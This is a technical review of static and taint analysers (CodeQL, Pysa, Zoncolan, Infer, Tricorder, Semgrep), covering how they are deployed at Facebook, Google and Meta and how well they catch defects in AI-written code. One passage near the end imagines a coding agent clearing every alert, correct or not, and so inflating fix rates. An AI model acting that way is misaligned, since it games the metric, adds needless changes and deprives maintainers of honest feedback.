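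Users then search the database with queries in a language called QL. Microsoft's *Run CodeQL in a database* describes QL as similar to SQL in its syntax but based on Datalog, a logic programming language, in its meaning. Datalog rules can refer to themselves, so a short definition can cover a flow of any length. In simplified notation:

```text
reaches(a, b)  if  step(a, b)
reaches(a, b)  if  step(a, c) and reaches(c, b)
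```

Here `step(a, b)` means that data moves directly from `a` to `b`, for example through an assignment or a function call. A query for SQL injection finds every source `a` and sink `b` for which `reaches(a, b)` holds, leaving out steps that make the data safe. In the pictures example, the data goes from `request.GET` to `user_id`, then to `owner`, `query` and `execute`. After finding one vulnerability, a security engineer can write a query for it and run the query on many other codebases to find variants.

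### Missing sources and sinks

A taint analyser cannot report a flow if its source or sink is missing from the analyser's lists. Even the list of sources for one language takes care to compile. *TaintRadar* (2026), which presents an analyser for PHP, includes the arrays that hold URL parameters, form fields and cookies, as well as functions such as `getallheaders()`, which returns a request's headers. Attackers control headers too, so an analyser without that function in its list would miss every attack that arrives through it.

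Companies add to the problem by wrapping common operations in their own functions. Trail of Bits, a security firm, warns in *CodeQL Analysis* that projects often do this with database calls and request handling, and that CodeQL misses data flows through these functions until someone describes them. The firm also warns that a build that reuses stored results may give CodeQL's extractor nothing to read and still report success. Queries on the resulting database find no vulnerabilities because it contains no code.

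### Sanitisers that analysers trust too much or too little

A sanitiser is an operation that makes tainted data safe, and whether it works depends on the sink. Python's `html.escape` replaces the characters that would let a visitor insert code into a web page, but it leaves `0 OR 1=1` unchanged because that text contains none of them. If a rule for SQL injection lists `html.escape` as a sanitiser, the analyser will miss the attack in the pictures example. *TaintRadar* therefore checks separately for each type of vulnerability whether the data is safe.

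Facebook calls sanitisers in Pysa a blunt tool because Pysa stops following data completely once the data passes through one. Engineers can instead have Pysa label a flow, which keeps the alert but lets them later filter out alerts for one particular combination of source and sink.

A sanitiser can also be in the wrong place. In `sanitize(sink(x))`, the program passes the untrusted `x` to `sink` first and cleans only the result. By default, Semgrep's taint rules treat everything inside a sanitiser's brackets as safe, so they do not report this call. Semgrep documents a setting, `exact: true`, that changes this.

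An analyser that trusts too few sanitising functions produces false positives. *YASA* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyser that the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group ran on about 7,300 of its applications. It reported 314 previously unknown flows of untrusted data, and the company's security experts confirmed 92 of them as vulnerabilities. Of the other 222, 179 passed through sanitising code that the tool did not fully recognise.

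### Code loaded at run time

The following Python code lets a visitor run any command on the server:

```python
os = importlib.import_module("os")
os.system(request.GET["command"])
```

The source and the sink are both standard, but Pysa misses the flow because it does not recognise that the variable `os` holds Python's `os` module. Facebook notes that engineers could extend Pysa to read the string `"os"` in this case. But a program can also take the module's name from a settings file or a database that the analyser may never have access to.

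A milder form of the problem occurs whenever the code doesn't determine which function a call will reach. If both `Bird` and `Airplane` have a method called `fly`, `x.fly()` may call either one. Zoncolan considers every function such a call might reach, which avoids missed flows but can add impossible ones. Semgrep takes a looser approach. According to its *data flow overview*, it ignores what `eval`-like functions do to the program's state and doesn't guarantee soundness.

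### Why a missing permission check is not a flow

Facebook uses this function to show what lies outside taint analysis:

```python
def admin_operation(request):
    if not user_is_admin():
        return Http404
    delete_user(request.GET["user_to_delete"])
```

The name of the user to delete goes from the request straight into `delete_user` without passing through `user_is_admin`, so deleting the first two lines of the body doesn't change the flow. A rule that treats `delete_user` as a sink will flag both the safe version and the unsafe one, and without that rule the analyser will flag neither.

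*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) lists missing authorisation checks among the flaws that pattern rules cannot detect. A company with strict conventions can sometimes catch them anyway, for example with a rule that flags any function calling `delete_user` without first calling `user_is_admin`. The rule would wrongly flag a function whose caller had already made the check, and it would miss a function that made the check but ignored the result. Someone would also have to write down which permission each sensitive operation needs, because the code may not specify it.

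Changing the code can help more than changing the analyser. If `delete_user` checks permission itself, no caller can leave the check out. Programmers can also pass the name through a function that returns it only if the person has permission. The analyser can then treat that function as a sanitiser and flag any flow that avoids it, though it would still not verify that the function applied the right policy.

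### The cost in machine time and expert labour

Pattern matching is fast because a tool can usually check each file separately. In an experiment, Lunghi and colleagues ran 225 Semgrep rules every time a language model finished a line of code. On one benchmark, however, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

Following untrusted data through a large program takes a lot of time and memory. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026) reports that precise analyses of whole large applications need hours and tens of gigabytes of memory. Even a Java program that only prints a greeting can depend on 3,000 classes of library code. Semgrep's free version follows untrusted data only within a single function. The paid version can follow it across files, and Semgrep recommends at least 8 gigabytes of memory per processor core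 for that analysis.

Analysers also differ greatly in speed. Facebook reported that Zoncolan could analyse more than 100 million lines of Hack in under 30 minutes, starting with no stored results. On 80 of Ant Group's applications, Wang and colleagues measured CodeQL at 9,300 lines a minute and their own tool at 31,800. At CodeQL's rate, 100 million lines would take about a week. This comparison is rough because the languages, machines and depth of analysis differed, but it helps to explain why Facebook designed an analyser around its own codebase. Pysa takes about an hour to give results on a proposed change to Instagram's server code.

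The work of writing rules also varies. A Semgrep pattern can be a single line, and Facebook says that supporting a new web framework in Pysa usually takes a few lines stating where data enters the server. Libraries take more work because engineers write flow models, which state which of a function's inputs can affect which of its outputs, to avoid analysing the library's code every time. Kishor and colleagues call this work tedious and prone to unsoundness, since omitting a flow causes the analysis to miss every vulnerability that depends on that flow. They have a language model draft the flow models and an algorithm check them, assuming the code does not use reflection, in which a program inspects or calls its own parts by name while running.

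Engineers have to redo much of the work for each language. Wang and colleagues counted 462,578 lines in CodeQL's libraries for six language groups, and found that only 4.5% of the CodeQL code they counted works for every language. Facebook's *mariana trench* (2021) introduced the company's third taint analyser, for its mobile apps, after Zoncolan for Hack and Pysa for Python. Ant Group's tool instead translates four languages into a common form, so the languages share an average of 77% of its rules for interpreting code. It passed 64% of the cases in a benchmark with the shared rules alone, and 74% after the engineers added rules for each language.

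Rules also need checking as code changes. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) ran the same 2024 release of CodeQL on C and C++ code from different years, taken from the same projects. The tool's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed defects and false positives, was 0.03 lower on average for code from one year later and 0.16 lower for code from nine years later.

Zoncolan's designers at Facebook started from hundreds of reports of past vulnerabilities and picked the classes that static analysis could catch. When someone discovers a new class of vulnerability, security engineers first decide whether another method, such as fuzzing, would suit it better. If they choose a Zoncolan rule, one of them reviews the first results by hand to confirm that the rule finds the intended problem, and suggests ways to remove false positives. Once the rule is precise enough, Facebook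 adds it to the main list of rules that Zoncolan runs on every code change.

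## Running analysers on every code change in a large company

An analyser's alert prevents a bug only if someone acts on it. Facebook found that developers either ignored Infer's alerts or fixed most of them, depending on where the alerts appeared.

### The same analysis in two places

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes Infer's first deployment at the company. Infer ran once a night over the whole Android codebase and produced a list of issues, which the Infer team read. The team assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team had worked hard on accuracy and believed that fewer than 20% of the alerts were false, yet developers fixed almost none of the assigned issues.

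The team then ran Infer on each diff when its author submitted it for review, and posted the alerts as comments in the review tool. The fix rate, the proportion of reported issues that developers resolve, rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its false positive rate had not changed.

Developers gave two explanations. Someone who receives a report about old code has to put aside their current problem and recall a different one, whereas an author whose code is under review is already thinking about it. Old issues are also hard to assign because the person who caused one may have changed teams or left the company. A comment on the diff that introduces a problem usually reaches someone who cares about it.

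Moving the alerts also changed which bugs developers saw, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. A nightly list includes bugs in code that has already landed, and some of that code may have run for years without trouble. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of developers who had met the same kinds of error at different times. Those who saw the error while compiling new code considered 74% of the issues real problems, compared with 21% among those who received a fix for code already in the codebase. Testing and review tend to remove the serious bugs first, so the ones that survive matter less. Some of Infer's improvement therefore probably came from reporting more important bugs, as well as from better timing.

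Facebook's fix rate counted any update to a diff that made the alert disappear, including when an author rewrote a safe line to clear the alert.

Google tried three times to get its engineers to use FindBugs, an analyser that looks for suspicious patterns in compiled Java. It began in 2006 with a dashboard of nightly results, which few people visited. Then a small team filed bug reports by hand, and in May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640. In the third attempt, FindBugs commented on proposed changes during code review, as Infer later did at Facebook. The tool sometimes presented old issues as new, and developers lost confidence in it because too many comments seemed wrong or pointless. They could also filter the comments individually, so two people working on the same code might see different results.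 Google dropped the integration in 2011. Alerts shown during code review can be useful, but only if developers find them worth reading.

### Reporting only what a diff introduces

Facebook aimed for Infer to finish within 15 to 20 minutes on an average diff, including the time to fetch the source code, build it, and analyse it with and without the change. An analyser that took an hour might comment after the reviewers had finished. Analysing a whole app could take longer than that, so Infer relied on its stored function summaries.

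By default, Infer reports only the issues that a diff introduces. It finds them by comparing the alerts from before and after the change. If a file has an old null error on line 120 and a developer adds ten lines near the top, the error moves to line 130, and a comparison by line number would report it as new. Infer instead matches alerts by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the type of bug and the parts of the error message that don't depend on the error's position. The hash stays the same when the error moves, so Infer doesn't report it again. The method also works when files move, but it could miss a new bug that has the same hash as an old one.

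Google's system, Tricorder, uses a simpler filter and by default shows most alerts only on lines the author changed. This works well for checks that look at one place at a time, but a change can also cause a problem elsewhere. If a developer deletes the only code that uses a variable, the unchanged declaration becomes pointless. Google therefore lets its check for unused variables report on unchanged lines. This problem is much more common with interprocedural analysers. In the SQL injection example, the diff made a database call exploitable without editing the function that contained it. Comparing complete sets of alerts suits these analysers better than filtering by line.

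Both methods leave existing bugs in place. Facebook still ran Infer over landed code and occasionally held events where developers worked through the results. By 2019 developers had resolved more than 100,000 issues that Infer had flagged, mostly on diffs.

The fix rate developers will tolerate depends on the type of bug. Infer's data-race detector, RacerD, had a fix rate of only about 50% by March 2018, but developers welcomed its reports because data races are hard to debug. Engineers used it while converting Facebook's Android app to run on several threads, and in a year they fixed over 2,500 of the issues it reported.

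### Zoncolan's security alerts

Lists of old issues are more useful to security engineers, whose job includes searching for vulnerabilities in other people's code. Facebook therefore used Zoncolan both on the whole codebase and on individual diffs. Security engineers could search the full list of alerts by project, source or sink, or the length of the path between source and sink. They filed a task for the product team when they found a real bug, explaining how to fix it, and reported false positives to Zoncolan's developers.

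By 2019, about a third of Zoncolan's alert categories were precise enough to run on diffs. The most reliable alerts went straight to the diff's author as comments explaining how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Less certain alerts went to the security engineer on call, who could block the diff. The rest appeared on the full list after the diff landed.

Facebook says that in 2018 Zoncolan helped its engineers find and triage more than 1,100 issues that needed immediate action. Zoncolan reported 46% of them directly to the code's authors, and on-call engineers handled another 33% before the code landed. Security engineers found most of the other 21% after the code landed, by writing new rules and running them over the whole codebase.

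Distefano and colleagues give several results for Zoncolan as of 2019:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to analyse over 100 million lines on a 24-core server | under 30 minutes |
| Share of severe security bugs detected | 43.3% |
| Severe issues stopped on diffs in six months | 211 |
| Severe issues found in landed code in the same six months | 122 |
| Share of alerts that led to action | about 80% |
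| Known bugs that Zoncolan had a category for but missed | about 11 |

The paper puts the action rate above 80% in one passage and close to 80% in another. Zoncolan found a larger number of severe bugs than either manual security reviews or the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. But the 43.3% is a share of the severe bugs that somebody found, and nobody knows how many others remained. The 11 missed bugs are likewise only those that another method exposed.

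### Tricorder and unhelpful alerts

Tricorder runs many separate analysers on each proposed change at Google and posts their results in Critique, the company's review tool. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) defines an effective false positive as any alert that a developer chooses not to act on. A correct alert therefore counts as an effective false positive if it confuses the developer, who then ignores it, while an incorrect alert does not count if it leads the developer to make the code clearer.

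One of Google's Java checks warned when a developer passed too many values to a text-formatting function that recognised only the placeholder `%s`. About once a week, a developer complained that the warning was wrong because the numbers of placeholders and values matched. The warning was right every time, because the developer had used other placeholders, which the function ignored. The team added a sentence to the message saying that only `%s` works, and the complaints stopped.

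Reviewers can click "Please fix" on an alert to ask the author to deal with it, and authors can often apply a suggested fix with a click. Either of them can click "Not useful". Google uses these clicks to calculate a rate for each analyser:

```text
not-useful rate = Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix)
```

An analyser whose "Not useful" rate reaches 10% goes on probation, and its owners must show that they are improving it. If the rate exceeds 25%, the Tricorder team may switch the analyser off immediately. In January 2018, Tricorder was analysing about 50,000 changes a day. Sadowski and colleagues (2018) report roughly 5,000 clicks a day on "Please fix", 3,000 on suggested fixes and 250 on "Not useful", which gives an overall "Not useful" rate of about 3%.

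That rate is a more reliable measure of how often alerts annoy people than of how often they are wrong. An alert that a developer ignores without clicking anything is an effective false positive, but the formula does not count it. In the 2015 data, Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 findings a day and received fewer than 800 clicks on "Please fix" and "Not useful" combined. Most of those findings were on unchanged lines, so they never appeared in a review, and Google could not measure how many of the remaining findings developers had read.

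Google is stricter still about compiler checks, which stop the program from building. These checks must never reject correct code. Before switching one on, the team finds every existing violation and sends the responsible developers a fix to approve. Google's engineers had left most old FindBugs warnings unfixed, but in a survey of developers who received one of these fixes, 57% were glad to have it and only 2% responded negatively.

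### Why Google chose simpler analyses than Facebook

As of 2018, Google's widely used analysers were mostly simple ones that matched patterns in the syntax tree or checked types. Sadowski and colleagues give an example of a bug that such analysers can find. Java programs often hash a 64-bit number `f` with the expression `f ^ (f >>> 32)`, which combines the number's upper and lower halves. If a developer later changes `f` to a 32-bit number, the code still compiles, but in Java shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places leaves it unchanged. The expression then combines `f` with itself and always gives 0. An analyser needs only the type of `f` to detect this error, and Google found and fixed 31 cases.

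Google kept to simple checks partly because its codebase held about two billion lines in a single repository. Any of that code could become part of any program, so analysing one change might in principle mean analysing everything. Google judged the initial investment too large. Advanced analysers would also have needed much work to reduce their false positives, and the company still had plenty of useful simple checks to write.

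Facebook and Google disagreed more about how serious a missed bug is than about how analysers work. Facebook started from the failures it most wanted to prevent. In a 2017 review of fixes, it found that most data races, security problems and null errors involved paths through several functions, which a simple check would have missed. Fixes to its phone apps were also slow to reach users, because Facebook shipped new versions weekly and some people did not install them. Google's engineers worked mainly on servers, where they could release a correction quickly and cheaply. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that the balance might be different for phone apps.

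### How rare defects affect the alerts

Keeping false alerts within a low tolerance is hard when most diffs have no defects. Suppose developers submit 10,000 diffs a day, 2% of which contain a defect, and an analyser flags half of the defective diffs and 1% of the clean ones. It would flag 100 defective diffs and 98 clean ones a day, so about half of the flagged diffs would be false alarms.

| | Defective diffs | Clean diffs | Total |
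|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| No alert | 100 | 9,702 | 9,802 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The analyser raises no alert on 99% of clean diffs, but almost half of its alerts are false because there are 49 clean diffs for every defective one. To catch the same 100 defects with no more than 10% of its alerts false, it can raise only 11 false alerts. That is about 0.11% of clean diffs, roughly a ninth of the original rate. Published false positive rates can therefore mislead unless it is clear what they are a percentage of. Infer's figure of less than 20% was a share of its alerts, whereas the 1% here is a share of clean diffs.

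The outcome also depends on who writes the code. If only 0.5% of diffs were defective, the same analyser would raise 25 true alerts and about 100 false ones. If 8% were defective, it would raise 400 true alerts and 92 false ones. A tool that developers trust on one group's code can therefore seem useless on another's. A company cannot assume that an analyser's record on human-written code will hold for AI-written code. Even if the defect rate stays the same, tripling the number of diffs triples the number of false alerts to handle.

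### When the author is an agent

Developers at Facebook disliked old issues because they were interruptions and it was unclear who should fix them. Neither objection applies to a coding agent, which can start on any issue at any hour, so Meta has returned to its list of old issues. Adams and colleagues describe RACER, an agent that makes routine code changes. In one mode, it collects issues from code quality dashboards, creates tasks, writes diffs and assigns reviewers. RACER was landing about 3,000 diffs a week, 59% of them without human revisions. That percentage is not comparable with Infer's fix rate, which measures alerts that developers resolved rather than diffs that an agent wrote.

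Google and Facebook once struggled to get developers to fix old issues, but a security team at Meta worried that developers were accepting AI-generated fixes too readily. The company builds frameworks that wrap risky functions from the operating system or other suppliers in safer versions (Meta, 2025). In Meta's podcast *Secure Mobile Frameworks* (2026), two of its engineers describe moving existing code to a framework that checks which app will receive a message. A simple analyser, Android Lint, identified about 1,300 places to change, and a language model helped to convert more than 1,000 of them. The engineers had expected developers to be slow to accept the diffs, but developers approved them faster than the team could validate them. Some reviewers did not know the code well enough to judge the changes, and some of the changes restricted messages too tightly. The team added a warning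 that AI had generated the code, and concluded that it should invest most in automated validation.

False alerts still take up human time wherever a person has to judge them. Meta (2026) argues that agentic development makes false positives from conventional tests unsustainable, because code changes so much faster. Meta responded by generating tests for individual risky diffs and making false alarms easy to dismiss. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) contacted engineers about 41 suspicious test results, of which 8 exposed real bugs, including 4 that would have caused serious failures. About 80% of the messages were false alarms, far above Google's 10% limit, but dismissing one took a few minutes at most. Engineers only had to answer a question, such as whether a value that used to be true should now be false, and did not have to read a test.

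This suggests that a limit on false alerts should depend on how much work each one causes, though 41 cases are too few to set a number. It also assumes that the engineer knows what the change was meant to do. Becker and colleagues recommend reporting at diff time because the author of the change has the most context then. A person supervising an agent may never have had that context. Some reviewers in Meta's security project did not have it.

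Speed still matters to people. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to explain why a test failed. It is one of 370 tools that now post findings in Critique. Half of its explanations appear within 56 seconds, which the team considers important because developers otherwise switch tasks or start debugging by hand. Google still judges such tools by developers' clicks, and users marked this one "Not helpful" in 5.8% of cases.

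Analysis delays add up for an agent, even though it does not lose its train of thought while waiting. In Meta's security project, the model had up to five attempts at each change. If each attempt required a 15-minute analysis, five would add 75 minutes. Fast analysis may therefore matter even more when an agent [revises its code in response to alerts](#) than when a person does.

The measures companies use to judge their analysers may also become unreliable. Fix rates and "Not useful" clicks are informative because people refuse to act on bad alerts. An agent told to clear every alert would push the fix rate towards 100% whether or not the alerts were right, and might make needless changes to correct code. The analyser's maintainers would then stop receiving the complaints that help them improve it. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026) reviewed 55 studies and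 found no system that used engineers' decisions about alerts to refine its own analysis, so people still have to do this refinement. Google already had analyser authors check a sample of results by hand before deployment. If agents became the main readers of alerts, companies would need to keep checking samples after deployment.

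## Which defects in AI-written code the analysers catch and miss

Fix rates and clicks show whether developers act on alerts, but measuring how many defects an analyser finds requires an oracle, which is a separate way of deciding which programs are defective. The oracle can be a test, an exploit that either works or fails, or a human or AI judge. Researchers can then calculate recall, the share of defective programs that the analyser flags, and precision, the share of flagged programs that are defective. An analyser that flags every program has perfect recall, but its precision only equals the share of all programs that are defective, so its flags don't help distinguish defective programs from the rest.

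### Insecure programs that work

Lunghi and colleagues measured both figures for Semgrep and Bandit on Python programs written by three open-weight models. They used three benchmarks with different oracles and counted only programs that did what the task asked.

SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks aimed at weaknesses on MITRE's list. Each task has ordinary tests and security tests, and a program counts as insecure if it fails the security tests.

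Each BaxBench task is to write a complete web server, and Lunghi and colleagues used 84 of these tasks. The benchmark runs each server in a container, a sealed-off environment, and launches exploits against it. A server counts as insecure if at least one exploit succeeds.

RiskyPy has 73 tasks. It includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution, so the benchmark favours those analysers. A language model judges whether each program contains an exploitable vulnerability.

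In the results below, a program counts as flagged if either analyser raised at least one alert. The figures for the two larger models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and Qwen2.5-72B, combine three runs over the same tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 5.6% |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
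| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 68.0% | 41.5% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% |
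| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 81.0% |

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers missed at least 94% of the insecure programs. Many of the weaknesses the benchmark targets have no code pattern that a rule could match. The function below, which is not from the benchmark, has such a weakness.

```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount > balance:
        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
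    return balance - amount
```

A `withdraw` function that subtracts the amount from the balance works for ordinary withdrawals, but `withdraw(100, -50)` returns 150, so a customer can create money by withdrawing a negative amount. A security test that tries a negative number exposes the flaw. A pattern rule misses it because subtracting one number from another is harmless in almost every program.

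On BaxBench, the analysers flagged a third of DeepSeek's exploitable servers, but flagged servers were no more likely to be exploitable than unflagged ones. The percentages imply that 22 of the 57 flagged servers (39%) were exploitable, compared with 46 of the 109 unflagged ones (42%). Semgrep's most frequent alert on this benchmark is for servers that listen on the address `0.0.0.0`, which accept connections from any network. That can be a mistake on a developer's laptop, but BaxBench requires it so that the tests can reach the server inside its container.

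Recall is much higher on RiskyPy, as expected from how its designers chose the tasks, but the analysers also flagged most of the secure programs. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that flags are barely more likely than chance to mark insecure code, since precision is only about 1.05 times the overall share of insecure programs. That ratio cannot rise much when an analyser flags most programs, so the programs with no alert are also informative. Across the three models, the judge found 54% of the flagged programs insecure and 42% of the others, so a clean result on RiskyPy was only mildly reassuring.

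The judge's verdicts are uncertain. Two software engineers labelled the same 50 programs to validate the judge, and they agreed with each other on only 33. One considered 30 of the programs secure and the other only 17. The judge matched their verdict on 28 of the 33 they agreed on. Some of the analysers' apparent mistakes on RiskyPy may therefore be differences of opinion about what counts as exploitable. The exploits in BaxBench leave less room for such disagreement, although a server that withstands them may have other flaws.

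These results also apply only to two mostly pattern-based analysers with standard rules. Lunghi and colleagues excluded CodeQL because they needed tools fast enough to run after every line. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human-validated labels for 1,080 AI-written samples, of which 61% were secure. Semgrep classed 60% as secure, close to the labelled share, but it often flagged the wrong samples, and only 65% of its reports matched the labels. CodeQL classed 80% as secure, and 61% of its reports matched.

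CodeQL flagged 20% of the samples, but 39% were insecure, so it missed about half of the insecure ones even if every flag was correct. If the match rates cover every sample, flagged or not, CodeQL found roughly 26% of the insecure samples and Semgrep 56%. If they cover only the flagged samples, CodeQL found 31% and Semgrep 67%.

Benchmark programs may put CodeQL at a disadvantage because its strength is following data through a large program, and a short sample may not include the source or the sink. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) also reports low recall and precision for CodeQL on benchmark code, but describes such tools as effective at finding unknown vulnerabilities across broad codebases. Low recall on short samples is therefore weak evidence of how CodeQL performs on a company's whole codebase.

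*Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) looked for missed flaws in 654 Python samples on which neither Bandit nor Semgrep raised an alert. A language model flagged 394 possible vulnerabilities in 235 of the samples (36%). This is not the rate of missed vulnerabilities in AI-written code, because the candidates still had to be tested with real exploits and the samples included security-sensitive code as well as AI-written code.

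### Library features that do not exist

An invented function or argument should be easier to catch, because a tool can compare each call with a description of the library. In the following Python code, the second argument is invented. `CountVectorizer`, which counts words in documents, has no `punctuation_pattern` setting.

```python
cv = CountVectorizer(stop_words='english',
                     punctuation_pattern=r'\W')
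```

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* takes this example from a language model's output. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) collected answers from six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, to three sets of Python problems that require libraries. They ran the code and counted an answer as containing an invented feature if it failed with one of four types of error, such as a missing module or an unknown attribute. By this count, between 8.1% and 40% of answers used features that did not exist.

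They then ran two type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, which work out what kind of value each expression holds and whether the code uses it correctly. Both had machine-readable descriptions of the libraries. People also checked a sample of 200 failures from each benchmark to see whether the tools had flagged the right problem and whether any static method could have caught it.

| | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
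|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Pyright, lowest to highest model | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Flagged by Mypy, lowest to highest model | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Hand-checked sample: flagged by either tool | 56.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Hand-checked sample: flagged for the right reason | 37.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| Hand-checked sample: a static method could catch it | 77.0% | 70.5% | 48.5% |

Pyright's overall range of 14% to 85% overstates what the tool recognised, because it includes any alert on a program that contains an invented feature, even if the alert concerns something else. In the hand-checked sample, the alert concerned the invented feature in about two thirds of the flagged cases on DS-1000, but only about a fifth on Odex. When an alert concerns something else, a developer can fix the reported problem and still leave the invented feature in place.

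Features invented by more capable models were not consistently easier or harder for the tools to catch. On DS-1000, Pyright flagged 75% to 85% of the features invented by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, and 39% to 52% of those invented by three smaller models. But on BigCodeBench, it flagged 14% to 24% for the larger models and 27% to 44% for the smaller ones. All six models are now old. Newer ones may invent features less often, but these figures are no reason to expect the remaining inventions to be easier to catch.

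Some of the gap between the tools' results and the estimated ceiling comes from Python itself. In the data library pandas, averaging one column of a table gives a different type of object from averaging two. An analyser must work out which case applies before it can determine which operations on the result are valid. The descriptions of libraries are also incomplete. A function that accepts only a one-dimensional list may be described as accepting any "list", so the tool doesn't flag a list of pairs. Miranda-Pena and colleagues think better tracking of data and control flow, including through small functions passed to other functions, would catch many more cases.

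Other failures depend on information that the code does not contain. If a request mentions a "dataset", a model may write code for a pandas table while the benchmark's test supplies a NumPy array. Analysing the code cannot show which one the person meant. On Odex and BigCodeBench, such problems caused more than 30% of the apparent inventions in the hand-checked sample. Vague tasks and faulty tests therefore account for part of the estimated ceiling, which might be higher for code written to a clear request.

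Compiled languages catch more of these mistakes before a program runs. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, gathered 86,726 AI-written programs in C, C++, Java and Rust that had failed with a compiler or run-time error. The compiler had rejected 52,669 of them, or 61%. Common causes included undeclared variables, missing imports and mismatched types. A compiler always rejects an undeclared name, so that mistake requires another attempt but cannot reach users. But the collection contains only programs that failed visibly, so it does not show how many errors a compiler lets through. Nogueira and colleagues also found that the programs often lacked basic checks on input or memory use, and a compiler may accept code without those checks.

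### Rules that only the project knows

Many companies have coding rules that no programming language or library defines. For instance, a company may forbid code that stores data from importing code that serves web pages, or require a test with every new command. Breaking such a rule may cause no immediate failure, but it can make the software harder to change safely.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tests whether free analysers detect such violations. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects and left another five pull requests correct. Most defects broke a project's rules, but a few, such as renaming a function without updating its callers, were visible from the code alone. Wynter ran nine free tools with their usual settings and counted a detection if a tool reported a relevant problem within three lines of the defect. For a missing test, a relevant alert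 anywhere in the file was enough.

| Tool | Planted defects in languages it analyses | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rust build and Clippy | 10 | 6 |
| Semgrep | 31 | 2 |
| Pylint (Python) | 7 | 1 |
| SonarQube Community | 9 | 1 |
| Ruff (Python) | 7 | 0 |
| clang-tidy (C++) | 12 | 0 |
| cppcheck (C++) | 12 | 0 |
| ESLint (TypeScript) | 1 | 0 |
| PMD (Java) | 1 | 0 |
| All nine together | 31 | 8 |

Rust did best because some of the projects' rules were part of their build, so the compiler could catch violations. Three of the planted defects created circular dependencies between packages, which Rust does not allow. One project's build settings also forbid a class of unsafe operations.

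A commercial checker, CodeAssure, detected all 31 defects, though it reported only some of the affected lines for seven of them. Wynter, who works for the company that sells CodeAssure, had configured it with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. The free tools had no such rules, although several of them accept custom ones. The comparison therefore measures the value of writing the rules down more than the quality of the checker. On one pull request, Pylint found all four calls that a change had broken, while CodeAssure reported only one.

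The researchers chose these defects, so the 8 out of 31 does not estimate what share of mistakes analysers catch in an AI model's ordinary work. It does show that a company cannot expect standard rules to catch violations of its own conventions. None of the tools produced false positives on the changed lines of the five correct pull requests.

### Human and AI patches for the same task

Comparing alerts on AI-written and human-written code is informative only if the code does the same job and is of similar length. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) ran three analysers on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for programming contests. OpenAI's o3 model drew more Pylint alerts on hard problems than on easy ones (an average of 9.6 against 6.4) but fewer per 100 lines of code (26 against 52), because its solutions to the hard problems were three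 times as long.

Most of those alerts concerned style. Security alerts were close to zero for every model that Huang and colleagues list, probably because contest problems rarely involve databases, passwords or web pages. Incorrect programs can distort the count too, since a program that leaves out half the work is shorter and simpler. They therefore also analysed the correct programs separately. They compared the models with one another but not with human programmers.

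Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, compared people with models on the same tasks. They chose 212 small, single-file changes that developers had made to eight open-source C projects, including the video software FFmpeg. They gave three models the old file and the developer's description of each change, allowed each model one attempt, and put its version in place of the developer's. The Clang Static Analyzer then examined both versions.

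| Alerts | Human code | GPT-4o code |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared names, syntax and type errors | 0 | 71 |
| Unsafe conversions between types | 34 | 64 |
| Null dereferences | 23 | 18 |
| Uninitialised variables | 4 | 4 |
| Memory freed twice or used after release | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 61 | 159 |

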